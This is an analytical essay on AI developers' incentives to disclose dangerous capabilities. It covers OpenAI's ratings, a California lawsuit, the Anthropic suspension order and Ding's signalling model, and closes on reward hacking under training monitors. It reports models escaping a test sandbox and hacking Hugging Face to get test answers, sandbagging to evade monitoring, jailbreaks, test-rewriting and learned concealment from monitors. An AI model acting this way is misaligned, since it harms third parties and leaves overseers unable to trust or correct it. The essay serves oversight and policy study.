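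OpenAI also treated two similar uncertainties in opposite ways. It couldn't rule out that the model had High cyber capability, so it assumed the model did. It also had no robust test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes, but in that case it assumed the model lacked the capability, even though its own network tests suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". The second assumption spared OpenAI a formal report on its internal safeguards, which it wasn't ready to produce. OpenAI acknowledged that its monitoring of internal use, which reviewed the model's actions only afterwards, would not have been adequate for such a report.

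The California Attorney General's Office told Nolan it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The steps it has announced since then followed a different event in July.

### Did the July models reach Critical?

That month, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. According to a California Assembly analysis, the models found a previously unknown flaw in the software connecting their sealed test environment to the internet and escaped. They inferred that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, might have the test answers, and broke into part of its systems to get them. KQED reports that the attack involved more than 17,000 automated actions. OpenAI said the models included GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had recently released with a High rating, and a more capable unreleased model.

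Several experts thought this met the definition of Critical, which would have required OpenAI to halt development. In *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has ...*, Nolan (2026) quotes Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, saying that "a plain reading" would put the models over the Critical threshold. OpenAI didn't directly answer whether they had crossed it and promised a technical report.

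The first part of the definition is hard to apply to the break-in. It requires exploits of all severity levels, and Johnston conceded that the ones used might not include the most severe, such as an exploit that takes over the core of an operating system. The exploits must also work in many well-defended systems, and the models are known to have attacked only a few. The second part fits better. Starting from the goal of doing well on a test, the models planned and carried out an intrusion that lasted several days. This meets the threshold only if their strategy was "novel" and their targets were "hardened", and the definition explains neither word.

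OpenAI has also described High in terms that would cover much of what happened. OpenAI wrote in a post on cyber resilience that High includes models able to develop working zero-day exploits against well-defended systems. By that description, one successful zero-day attack is evidence of High, and Critical requires much more. But a company that rates itself decides how much more, and it can avoid an unwelcome rating by deciding that its own description doesn't quite apply.

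The break-in also revived the February dispute, since a model that attacks for days has considerable autonomy. OpenAI later said, based on retrospective tests, that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the break-in, which makes the argument over internal safeguards look much less like a technicality. But the framework requires internal safeguards for large-scale internal use, and the break-in happened during a test, so even the critics' reading might not have required them there.

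### What the state has done

In August, California opened a formal investigation of the break-in. The California Attorney General's Office announced at the end of September that it had ordered OpenAI to provide information, in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). It sued OpenAI in mid-November. The office's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) says the suit accuses OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026) reports that the Attorney General blames the break-in on the lack of safeguards.

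This suit was filed over an incident, so it isn't a penalty for the High rating. It could still affect later ratings, because a plaintiff who alleges that a company knowingly took a risk will want documents showing what the company knew. A published High rating is such a document, so a cautious lawyer might advise the next company to write less down.

SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents, but Mission Local reports that the state did not think the break-in met the threshold. Most of the incident categories in the law require death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. One covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, even if no one is hurt. It applies only if the behaviour shows materially increased catastrophic risk and occurs outside a test designed to elicit it.

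### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

On 7 August OpenAI published a second precautionary statement, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), about Astra, a model it was preparing for release. Astra had taken no part in the break-in. OpenAI said it had concluded the night before that it couldn't rule out Critical capability in the model. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet new security requirements and began monitoring all of the model's work as an agent. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* suggests this may have been the first time a leading developer committed to slowing its own model over cyber concerns. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the administration voluntarily.

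OpenAI gave more detail on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had stopped one kind of training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold. Many research tasks involving Astra were also still paused. Monitoring added about 20 percent to the computing power used by the work being monitored.

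This was less than the halt in the framework. In February, "cannot rule out" had been enough for OpenAI to treat a model as High. If it had applied the same rule in August, it would have treated Astra as Critical and stopped developing it until it had specified suitable safeguards. Instead, it paused the work that fell short and continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. OpenAI could argue that it ended the halt almost immediately by specifying those controls, since it also writes the standard that the safeguards have to meet.

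OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in mid-August that the company was rewriting it. Two weeks later, OpenAI designated Astra as Critical under the old definition.

OpenAI published that announcement, *Path to Astra* (2026), on 1 September. Experts had tested Astra on a well-defended browser and operating system. The model found unknown flaws in the browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the computer when someone opened a web page. In the operating system, it found a way to give an ordinary user account full control. It also discovered and used two zero-days during a test meant to involve only known flaws.

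OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, two days after the designation and 27 days after the first warning. Most of the delay therefore came before the designation, which itself added very little. By the time OpenAI called the model "Critical" without qualification, it had already built the safeguards and was ready to say they were sufficient.

### The evidence for Critical

OpenAI's evidence for the designation came from its own evaluation. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that Astra's training data might have included some of the test material, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra found the two zero-days during this second test. It also produced working attacks much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, with far less output.

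The scores reflect the wider access OpenAI planned for defenders, not the default settings, so they suit a measure of capability but overstate what an ordinary user could get. The experts examined one browser and one operating system, while the first part of OpenAI's definition requires many systems. OpenAI promised in August to have government agencies and safety organisations test Astra, but it cited no results from them when it announced the rating. Still, the gap between Sol and Astra suggests that OpenAI's threshold between High and Critical marks a real jump in ability. The comparison doesn't settle the July dispute, because it leaves out the more capable model in the break-in.

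A correct rating also depends on the model doing its best in tests. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes sandbagged, or deliberately gave poor answers, on questions about subjects like biology. In some cases the model mentioned avoiding deployment restrictions in its reasoning. OpenAI disclosed this, and also reported in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra could sandbag undetected when testers pushed it to evade monitoring. Neither finding helps sell a model, and both give outsiders a reason to doubt future low ratings.

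### What the declarations cost and gained

OpenAI slowed down because of both the break-in and the ratings, and its August announcement covered the two together. In September it attributed the two-week training pause to the break-in, so the table leaves the pause out. The possible Critical rating led to the strictest security rules for work on Astra and the monitoring of all Astra's tool use.

| Declaration in 2026 | Main costs | Main gains |
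|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex treated as High, 5 February | Delayed API access, false alarms, the Midas Project's complaint | Safeguards in place before firm proof of danger |
| Critical not ruled out for Astra, 7 August | Paused research, extra monitoring, delayed release | Time to strengthen and test safeguards |
| Astra designated Critical, 1 September | Limited access to advanced cyber functions, interruptions to legitimate work | A definite public claim that outsiders can test |

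Some of these burdens fall on customers. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards could slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security. A ChatGPT user may be able to review the action and continue, but a task running through the API stops. OpenAI initially limited advanced security work to a small group of testers, so some network defenders had to wait.

The clearest gain was better preparation. In tests of ways to get around the models' safeguards, Astra refused 91.5 percent of harmful cyber requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 percent. OpenAI also built a simulation based on the break-in, in which a model could attack the surrounding systems instead of doing its assigned task. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried to attack those systems in 56 percent of tests and Astra never did. OpenAI could have made these improvements without announcing a rating, but the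 announcement gave it a public reason to finish them before the release and gave outsiders a claim they could test.

Any gain in credibility is harder to measure. The July critics had asked why OpenAI wouldn't use the Critical label, and six weeks later it did. But OpenAI's High rating of GPT-5.3-Codex in February was followed first by a complaint. That complaint was possible only because of the rating, since the disputed duty would not have applied if OpenAI had rated the model just below the threshold.

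### How a binding promise can discourage caution

The law may strengthen this incentive. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires developers of the most powerful models to publish a safety framework and comply with it if their annual revenue exceeds $500 million.

The law largely lets each developer decide what its framework says. A developer must describe how it approaches defining thresholds, but it doesn't have to set a number, use a particular test or promise to pause. A vague framework can therefore comply with the law, and is harder to enforce than a specific one. A developer can also loosen its framework if it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days.

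A company that declares High as a precaution may also take on more legal risk than one that declares nothing. Suppose a company thinks there is a 30 percent chance that its model is High. If it declares High, its promised duties apply, and there might be a 25 percent chance that the state finds it fell short on one of them. If it declares nothing, it gets into trouble only if the model is High (30 percent), someone proves it (say 50 percent) and a court finds the company's judgement unreasonable (say 20 percent). Multiplied together, these give a 3 percent risk. The numbers are invented, but declaring is riskier whenever the company is unsure of both the rating and its safeguards.

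Defenders of the law can reply that it forbids a developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. It also forbids a large developer from making such statements about its compliance with its framework. A company that knew its model was High and publicly denied it would be taking a serious legal risk. A large developer must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results when it releases a model, so it can't lawfully omit the subject entirely.

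The reply is much weaker when the company is uncertain. The ban doesn't apply to a statement made in good faith that was reasonable under the circumstances. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex was High, and Irregular found that the model solved none of its multi-stage scenarios, so OpenAI could probably have called it "not shown to be High" without breaking the law. The law also sets no minimum effort for testing, so a company with weak elicitation can truthfully report a low score.

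The good-faith exception covers statements but not a failure to follow the framework. A company therefore has a defence if it underrates its model in good faith, but not if it overrates the model in good faith and then misses one of the resulting duties. In the second case, it can only hope for a smaller penalty, since the amount depends on how severe the violation is. According to a California Assembly analysis, legislators added the exception late, in the same round of changes that cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

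A single fine of $1 million per violation is at most 0.2 percent of the annual revenue of any company the law covers, so it is unlikely to decide a rating by itself. Publicity and other lawsuits probably matter more. Legislators could still remove the imbalance with a safe harbour, a promise to waive some or all of the penalty for those who report a problem. The safe harbour could protect a company that adopts a higher rating as a precaution, states which safeguards it still lacks and sets a date for adding them. Without the last two conditions, a company could declare High and ignore the duties that come with it.

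### Two frameworks

OpenAI has since separated its strictest promise from the document it uses to comply with California's SB 53. That document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, repeats the definitions of High and Critical almost word for word as Tiers 2 and 3, but it doesn't require development to halt at Tier 3. It mentions that OpenAI has treated models as over a threshold when it couldn't rule that out, but doesn't commit the company to doing so.

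The halt rule remains in the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) says includes practices that go beyond legal requirements. Breaking that rule after May would probably not violate OpenAI's framework under SB 53, though a misleading statement about the rule could still be unlawful.

The change came three months after the Midas Project's complaint, and we would expect such a change if legal risk discourages firm promises. But OpenAI also needed a document for the European Union's code of practice on AI, which covers risks that the Preparedness Framework leaves out, such as harmful manipulation. We can't tell from the timing alone which reason mattered more.

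### Why OpenAI declared anyway

OpenAI's ratings had real drawbacks for the company, but it still chose the higher rating when the evidence was uncertain. This counts against the simplest version of the worry, that a company will always underrate its models if a higher rating creates more work.

One likely reason is that someone might have discovered an underrating. British and American government testers had early access to GPT-5.3-Codex, and OpenAI planned to let government agencies test Astra too. Employees can ask for summaries of the test results and the recommended rating, and SB 53 protects staff who work on these risks if they report serious dangers. By September, California was investigating the company. All of this raised q, the chance of discovery, and probably M, the extra penalty for an omission.

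A high cyber rating can also be good advertising, because customers can infer from it that the model is unusually capable, and network defenders want the same abilities as attackers. When OpenAI released Astra, it called the model the most capable it had ever broadly deployed and repeated the Critical rating in the next sentence. A warning about dangerous powers is mostly bad news for a file-reading add-on, but it may attract buyers to a leading AI model and so lower L. OpenAI's leaders may also have thought the danger was real. These explanations are compatible, and the public record doesn't show how much each one mattered.

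We can infer little from OpenAI's conduct about companies that face less scrutiny or have less to gain from looking powerful. We can't even infer that OpenAI always chooses the higher rating. It gave GPT-5.3-Codex the benefit of the doubt on autonomy. It also called Astra the first model at the Critical level, which means it never publicly gave that rating to the unreleased model from July. A decision not to raise a rating usually leaves much less evidence than a decision to raise one.

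Test scores from many models and several companies would be more informative. If far more scores fell just below the preset levels than just above them, that would suggest developers were adjusting their tests or models to avoid the higher rating. To check this, outsiders would need to know the levels in advance and see the scores of models that the companies decided not to give the higher rating.

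## Government orders and faster rivals: what a capability warning can bring

OpenAI wrote most of the duties that followed from its own ratings. A developer has much less control over how governments and competitors react to a warning, and a rater can't remove the risk of a harmful reaction by changing its scoring rules. In June 2026 the US government made Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and some observers blamed the order on Anthropic's own descriptions of its technology as dangerous.

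### What Anthropic had disclosed

When Anthropic warned in April about Claude Mythos Preview, the restricted model that had found serious software flaws, it also started Project Glasswing to help defenders fix them. Two newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, followed in early June. Fable 5 was built on Mythos, with safeguards to block users from its strongest cyber abilities.

When Anthropic released Fable 5, it also said that someone would probably find a universal jailbreak one day, a technique that gets around a model's safeguards for a wide range of requests. By June it had therefore told the public that the underlying model was dangerous and that its safeguards were imperfect.

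### The order of 12 June

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't easily sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. They returned on 1 July, 19 days later.

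The government did not publish the order, its reasons or its legal basis. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) cites an official who confirmed that the Commerce Department sent the letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* suggests that the department most likely relied on a 2018 export control law, which lets it privately tell a company that it needs a licence. The department has often sent such letters about chip sales to China, but never one that covered every foreigner in the world.

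Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the security concern. It understood from officials that they had learned of a jailbreak for Fable 5 that essentially meant asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic reviewed a demonstration and found that it exposed a few minor, known vulnerabilities. It said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak. It called the order a misunderstanding and warned that the same standard would halt nearly all new releases by leading developers.

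The government's account comes mostly from one adviser and from press reports. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) describes a post by David Sacks, co-chair of the President's council of science advisers. Sacks said that the White House had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix or withdraw Fable 5, and that Amodei had declined. The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's researchers had used Fable 5 to get information useful for cyberattacks, and that Amazon's chief executive had called the Treasury Secretary about it. RANE (2026), a risk analysis company, says the report made the White House worry about Chinese access to Mythos 5.

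Both sides therefore agree that the dispute was about a way around the safeguards, but disagree about how serious it was. Some independent evidence supports the government's concern. On 9 June, testers at Britain's AI Security Institute announced that within hours they had built a jailbreak that drew out malicious answers. After two more days of work, they could sometimes get the model to carry out several malicious steps in a row. They described this as substantial progress towards a universal jailbreak, though nobody has established that their work influenced the order.

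### Was Anthropic punished for disclosure?

Some people, such as the cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus, argue that a company's own warnings can prompt a government order. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes him as saying that a company which describes its product as "a munition in every press release" will eventually find a government that believes it.

The timing doesn't support this very well. Anthropic gave its warning in April, and the order came more than two months later, within days of Fable 5's release and the jailbreak reports. The reported trigger was also something Anthropic had not declared. Amazon could have found the same problem even if Anthropic had never mentioned cyber abilities, and the US government had helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch, so silence would have hidden little from either of them.

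Still, the warning may have contributed to the order. A jailbreak is more alarming when it unlocks more powerful abilities, and Anthropic had publicly warned that its model's abilities were formidable. If Anthropic is right that GPT-5.5 could do the same things, the jailbreak alone can't explain why only Anthropic received an order. One possible explanation is Anthropic's reputation for having built something uniquely dangerous.

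Politics may also have influenced the order. In February, President Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused contract terms that would have allowed any lawful use, including autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The Pentagon then declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, and Anthropic sued. Sacks had accused the company of "fear-mongering" to obtain favourable regulation. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the administration, wrote that he couldn't tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or extreme concern about national security. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* makes much the same point, and notes that the decision followed no formal testing process or agreed threshold.

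The form of the order doesn't show whether the government was concerned about China or about the jailbreak in general. A ban on foreign users fits a concern about China better, because it would not stop an American criminal with the same jailbreak. But export law may simply have been the quickest tool available.

If Sacks's account is accurate, Anthropic might have avoided the order by withdrawing Fable 5 when the White House asked. The government would then have penalised it for refusing, and its earlier candour would be only background. On the public evidence, this explanation seems at least as likely as a penalty for disclosure.

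### The limit on GPT-5.6

OpenAI's case two weeks later is a useful comparison because the company was on much better terms with the administration. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that the White House's cyber and science policy offices asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to government-approved partners. Axios describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch.

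OpenAI complied, and the limited release began on 26 June. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says the company had shown the government its plans and the model's capabilities in advance, and was starting with a small group at the government's request. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) describes a process in which OpenAI sent customers' names and officials responded. *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026) reports that the White House cleared a general release for 9 July after technical tests and talks, so the delay was about two weeks.

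OpenAI had rated the model High for cybersecurity, but there is no sign that the rating prompted the request. Axios' source said the government intervened because the model had "Mythos-like" capability. In its announcement, OpenAI mentioned the request and said the model fell short of Critical, but didn't give the High rating as a reason for the limit. When OpenAI rated GPT-5.3-Codex High in February, the government made no such request. This suggests that a High rating wasn't enough by itself, though the comparison is imperfect because officials became much more worried about cyber capabilities after Anthropic's announcement in April.

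OpenAI had privately shown officials what the model could do, and they then asked it to hold back. A company that cared only about launching on time might conclude that it should show officials less. Anthropic's experience is evidence against that conclusion. The government interrupted a product that customers already relied on, which is probably worse for a company than a late start.

The GPT-5.6 request also weakens the purely political explanation of the June order, since the administration restricted a company it wasn't fighting. It doesn't rule that explanation out, because politics could be why Anthropic received a legal order while OpenAI received a request. The difference could also reflect OpenAI's cooperation or the fact that Fable 5 was already on sale.

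### What developers can learn from secret criteria

Developers have little evidence about which kinds of disclosure are safe. The June events are consistent with at least four rules, in which the government restricts very capable models, models with weak safeguards, companies that refuse requests, or companies it dislikes. Each rule would call for different behaviour. A company that believes the first may describe its next model more modestly. One that believes the second may work harder on safeguards, but it may also let fewer outsiders test them because of what followed Amazon's report.

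The government was supposed to have set out a regular process by now. An executive order of 2 June directed agencies to create a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before release. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning research organisation, notes that the order states it does not authorise any mandatory licence for new models. It argues that the restrictions imposed on Anthropic ten days after the order made the framework voluntary in name only.

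The administration finished the framework by its 1 August deadline. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the administration would not disclose the contents, who had seen them or when companies would start using them. Allen (2026) explains in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that Protect Democracy, a non-profit, requested the text under freedom of information law and then sued. On 30 October the White House's cyber office replied that it was withholding everything it had found. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) counts 30 records and 60 pages, including a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the office refused despite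 an agreement with the non-profit in September.

If the government keeps its criteria for restricting models secret, even developers it would not restrict may withhold alarming test results. Suppose two developers each have such a result, and the government would restrict the first one's model but not the second's. A restriction would mean a loss of 100 for either developer. Publishing is otherwise worth 20 to each, and neither expects anyone to discover an unpublished result. If the criteria are public, the second developer knows its model won't be restricted, so it publishes. If the criteria are secret and each developer sees a 50 percent chance of a restriction, the expected loss of 50 exceeds the gain of 20, so neither publishes.

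Unpredictability can also encourage disclosure. If each developer in the example thought the chance of a restriction was only 10 percent, the expected loss would be 10 and both would publish, including the one that would have stayed silent under public criteria. Unpredictability therefore discourages disclosure mainly when developers think a restriction is fairly likely, and the June order probably made one seem more likely.

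There is a reasonable argument for keeping some of the criteria secret. Tech Policy Press warns that developers can arrange their training to stay under a published limit on computing power, or improve a model afterwards without crossing it. Classified tests are harder to prepare for. But the government could keep the test questions secret and still publish who decides, what a company must do to get a restriction lifted, and how it can appeal. In June, Just Security similarly suggested that the Commerce Department could explain what threat it was addressing and what steps would remove it.

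So far the secrecy hasn't stopped the largest developers from declaring dangerous capabilities. OpenAI designated Astra as Critical in September. Smaller companies, with fewer contacts in Washington, may be more cautious.

### Why a safety warning tells a rival about progress

Competitors may punish a laboratory for a warning even when the government does nothing. Ding models this with one laboratory that may publish a warning and one rival that reads it.

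The laboratory knows three things that the rival doesn't: whether its tests have found verifiable evidence of a danger, whether its research is advanced, and how much it would cost to prepare a warning. A warning proves that the danger is real but contains no information about research progress. Once it appears, outside defenders take precautions such as patching software. The rival then either keeps to its schedule or speeds up.

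The warning still suggests that the laboratory is advanced, because advanced projects find dangers more often. In Ding's numerical example, a fifth of all projects find one. Of those, 70 percent are advanced, compared with 10 percent of the others. By speeding up, the rival gains 10 if the laboratory is advanced and nothing if it isn't. Either way, it loses 3, plus another 3 in extra accident risk if the danger is real. Without any news, the rival expects to lose 1.4 by speeding up, so it doesn't. If it could see that a randomly chosen laboratory had found a danger, it would expect to gain 0.7 × 10 − 6 = 1, and would speed up. When the danger is real, the rival breaks even if it thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the laboratory is advanced.

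The laboratory anticipates this. Suppose a warning is worth 4 to it before costs, and the cost of preparing one is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 12. If the rival speeds up, an advanced laboratory loses 3 because it has a valuable lead to protect, while any other laboratory loses 1.

- If the rival never reacted, both kinds of laboratory would warn whenever the cost was below 4. Then 70 percent of warnings would come from advanced laboratories, and the rival would want to react.
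- If the rival always reacted, advanced laboratories would warn only when the cost was below 1, and the others when it was below 3. Only about 44 percent of warnings would then come from advanced laboratories, and reacting wouldn't pay.

The outcome lies between these extremes. The rival speeds up after about 61 percent of warnings, just often enough to keep the share of warnings that come from advanced laboratories at 60 percent. Among laboratories that have found a danger, 18 percent of the advanced ones and 28 percent of the others publish a warning. If a warning would cost 3 to prepare, an advanced laboratory withholds it and any other laboratory publishes it, although the evidence of danger is the same.

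This pattern is a problem for anyone who uses warnings to judge danger, because the laboratories that publish least are the most likely to find something to warn about.

### Rewards and confidential reports

An obvious remedy is to reward laboratories for warning. In the example, 3.25 of the 4 points are already an outside reward, and the other 0.75 is the laboratory's own benefit from a lower risk of accident. The table shows rewards of different sizes. The reporting rates in its first two rows are calculated from Ding's formulas. The last row adds a confidential channel that lets a laboratory inform some of the defenders without the rival knowing. Percentages in the second and third columns are shares of the laboratories that have found a danger, and include confidential reports.

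| Outside reward | Advanced laboratories reporting | Other laboratories reporting | Public warnings after which the rival speeds up | Change in accident risk, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 5% | 11% | −0.020 |
| 1.725 | 11% | 18% | 38% | −0.039 |
| 3.25 | 18% | 28% | 61% | −0.024 |
| 6.25 | 33% | 50% | 100% | +0.077 |
| 3.25, with a confidential channel | 31% | 33% | 8% | −0.159 |

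A larger reward produces more warnings, but the rival also reacts to more of them. Up to a point, the extra precautions outweigh the risk added by the rival's reactions. In the fourth row they don't, and the public would be safer if nobody could warn. An observer who looked only at the warnings would miss this, because the warnings would be just as accurate as before and the share from advanced laboratories would hardly change.

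This matters for ratings because credit for publishing a warning works like Ding's reward. If a rival is watching, too much credit can do harm even if it stays out of the danger grade. In the first section, that separation seemed enough to make raising B a harmless way to encourage honesty.

Ding finds that public warnings always reduce accident risk when laboratories get no reward for issuing them. A laboratory in that position warns only to prevent an accident that would harm it too, so it wouldn't warn if the rival's reaction made the accident more likely. If warning brings any outside benefit, including good publicity or a safe harbour, it is no longer guaranteed to reduce risk. But without a reward, laboratories have so little reason to warn that the example also allows an outcome in which they all stay silent.

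The confidential channel works much better than a larger reward. In the example, a confidential report reaches fewer defenders than a public warning, so it is worth 3.75 instead of 4. An advanced laboratory that reports confidentially gives up 0.25 but avoids the loss of 3 it would suffer if the rival sped up after a public warning, so it prefers confidentiality whenever the chance of a reaction is above 0.25 ÷ 3, or about 8 percent. If the rival reacted more often than that, all advanced laboratories would leave the public channel and the rival would no longer benefit from reacting. The rival therefore limits how often it reacts, and about two thirds of the advanced laboratories that report still do so publicly.

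A law that made every laboratory publish its dangerous findings would have the opposite effect, because the rival would react to each one. Ding suggests combining voluntary public warnings with compulsory test records that an oversight body keeps confidential. The body could then see which findings the laboratories chose not to publish.

### How far to trust the model

These results are theoretical, and the numbers in Ding's example are illustrative. Advanced laboratories withhold more only if they have more to lose from a rival's reaction. The result would reverse if their lead were so large that news of it made the rival give up. The model also has only one rival, which makes one decision, and an accident harms both companies. Ding shows that the main results survive if preparation costs follow some other patterns, or if rivals differ in their costs of speeding up, although the advanced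 share of warnings then rises a little with the reward.

Real warnings also come mixed with other information, unlike the ones in the model. Anthropic published summaries of Mythos Preview's test scores with its April warning, so competitors didn't need to infer its progress. OpenAI's chief executive called the presentation "fear-based marketing", and OpenAI soon expanded its own programme giving cyber defenders access. But that programme had existed since February, and Ding says it's impossible to tell from the public record whether the warning changed OpenAI's release plans. A reaction unrelated to safety is better documented. OpenAI has reported that it began working on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question in mathematics, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere.

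The confidential channel also depends on the recipient not using the report against the laboratory. The GPT-5.6 request makes this doubtful for a channel run by the US government. The request may have been sensible, but a developer deciding whether to report a finding early would take it into account. A body that could pass technical findings to defenders but couldn't restrict a release would be closer to the channel in the model.

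### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic has withheld evidence for the reason Ding describes, or a similar one. In the autumn of 2026 it let the evaluator METR examine how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR saw internal data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and interviewed staff. Anthropic kept the right to remove non-public information from the published version, and METR could disclose any such removals.

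METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was withholding confidential details "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI was probably responsible for most of the increase.

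This only partly resembles Ding's model. The rival in the model reacts to news that the laboratory is ahead, and Anthropic allowed METR to publish that kind of news. Anthropic removed the supporting details, which might show competitors how to catch up and are closer to an ordinary trade secret. We also can't tell from Anthropic's stated reason whether it was more worried about the danger of a faster race or about losing its lead, because either concern would lead to the same redactions. There is no reason to think a rating played any part.

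*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of a risk report that Anthropic wrote in August. In the public version, Anthropic said AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of ...". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below 2, which it thought more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. The public statement matched Anthropic's best estimate, but public readers couldn't see how close that estimate was to 2 or how uncertain it was.

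In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold by then. Outsiders know this only because Anthropic gave METR the private version of its report. A company that gave no outside evaluator access would have avoided the criticism.

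### The case for publishing the evidence

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had argued in September that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) focuses on loss of control, the risk that AI systems escape human direction. Cotra argues that nobody yet knows how to measure this risk reliably, so a developer's claim to be safe is usually too vague for an auditor to confirm or refute. She thinks the field first needs more evidence.

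She gives three reasons to make it public. Companies could copy each other's safety methods and find out whether they work. Scientists outside the companies could help set standards, and their incentives are different because they would suffer from a catastrophe but gain less from faster progress. Readers could also judge the evaluators, which would make it harder for a company to hire a lenient one.

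A confidential channel provides little of this. Cotra says people have tried to get companies to exchange evidence privately and found it very difficult, for social and legal reasons. Even a successful exchange would leave out the outside scientists. Her argument is therefore an objection to Ding's most promising remedy, which protects a laboratory's lead by keeping its findings from the public.

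The two positions mostly concern different information, so they conflict less than they seem to. Cotra wants competitors to learn how a company monitors its models or trains them to behave, and a rival that copies those methods becomes safer. Anthropic wanted to withhold information that could help a rival build stronger models. On many subjects, a company can publish the first kind of information without the second. Cotra also accepts that evaluators will have to redact some intellectual property.

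Evidence about how fast AI is improving AI is hard to publish because the figures that show outsiders how large the risk is may also show competitors which methods work. METR compromised by publishing a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers can't check the missing evidence, but they know that it exists and that METR's conclusions depend on it. That puts them in a better position than the readers in Jin, Luca and Martin's experiments, who had to notice for themselves that information had been left out. Mowshowitz would go further and have Congress demand the full report. Elected officials could then check METR's reasoning without informing competitors, provided Congress kept the report secret.

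## AI models in training: penalties that reward concealment

When a developer trains an AI model, the developer is the rater and the model is the rated party. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a program or another model scores the attempt, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. After many thousands of attempts, the model mostly does whatever earned the best scores.

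AI models in training can sometimes get the best scores by cheating. For example, a coding model that gets a point when its program passes a set of tests can also get the point by rewriting the tests. Researchers call this reward hacking. A common response is to add a monitor, often another language model, that reads the model's actions and written reasoning. If the monitor detects cheating, the attempt gets no points.

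This penalty is a disclosure-based rating to the extent that the monitor relies on what the model writes. If the model's reasoning mentions a plan to rewrite the tests, the model has in effect disclosed the cheating and probably loses the point for that attempt. It is more likely to keep the point if it cheats in the same way without mentioning the plan.

### Selection without intent

Unlike a company, a model can learn to conceal its cheating without intending to. Suppose some of a model's cheating attempts happen to mention the trick and others don't. If the monitor catches more of the attempts that mention it, the others receive more reward on average, and training makes them more common, even if the model doesn't know that a monitor exists.

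Hochberg (2026), in *Fixed or just hidden?*, compares this process to natural selection. He defines concealed cheating as cheating that the monitor detects less often than open cheating, "whatever the reason". The comparison is imperfect because mutations arise regardless of whether they are useful, while training pushes a model towards whatever raises its expected reward. A penalty can therefore create behaviour that the monitor misses, as well as favour such behaviour that was already there.

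A model may also fail to mention a shortcut even when there is no penalty. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) notes that some hacks are so simple that a model can carry them out without written reasoning, so whether it mentions them depends on its habits. Silence alone therefore doesn't prove concealment. But some models do reason about their scores. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on "verbalized metagaming", which is written reasoning about how the model will be graded or rewarded.

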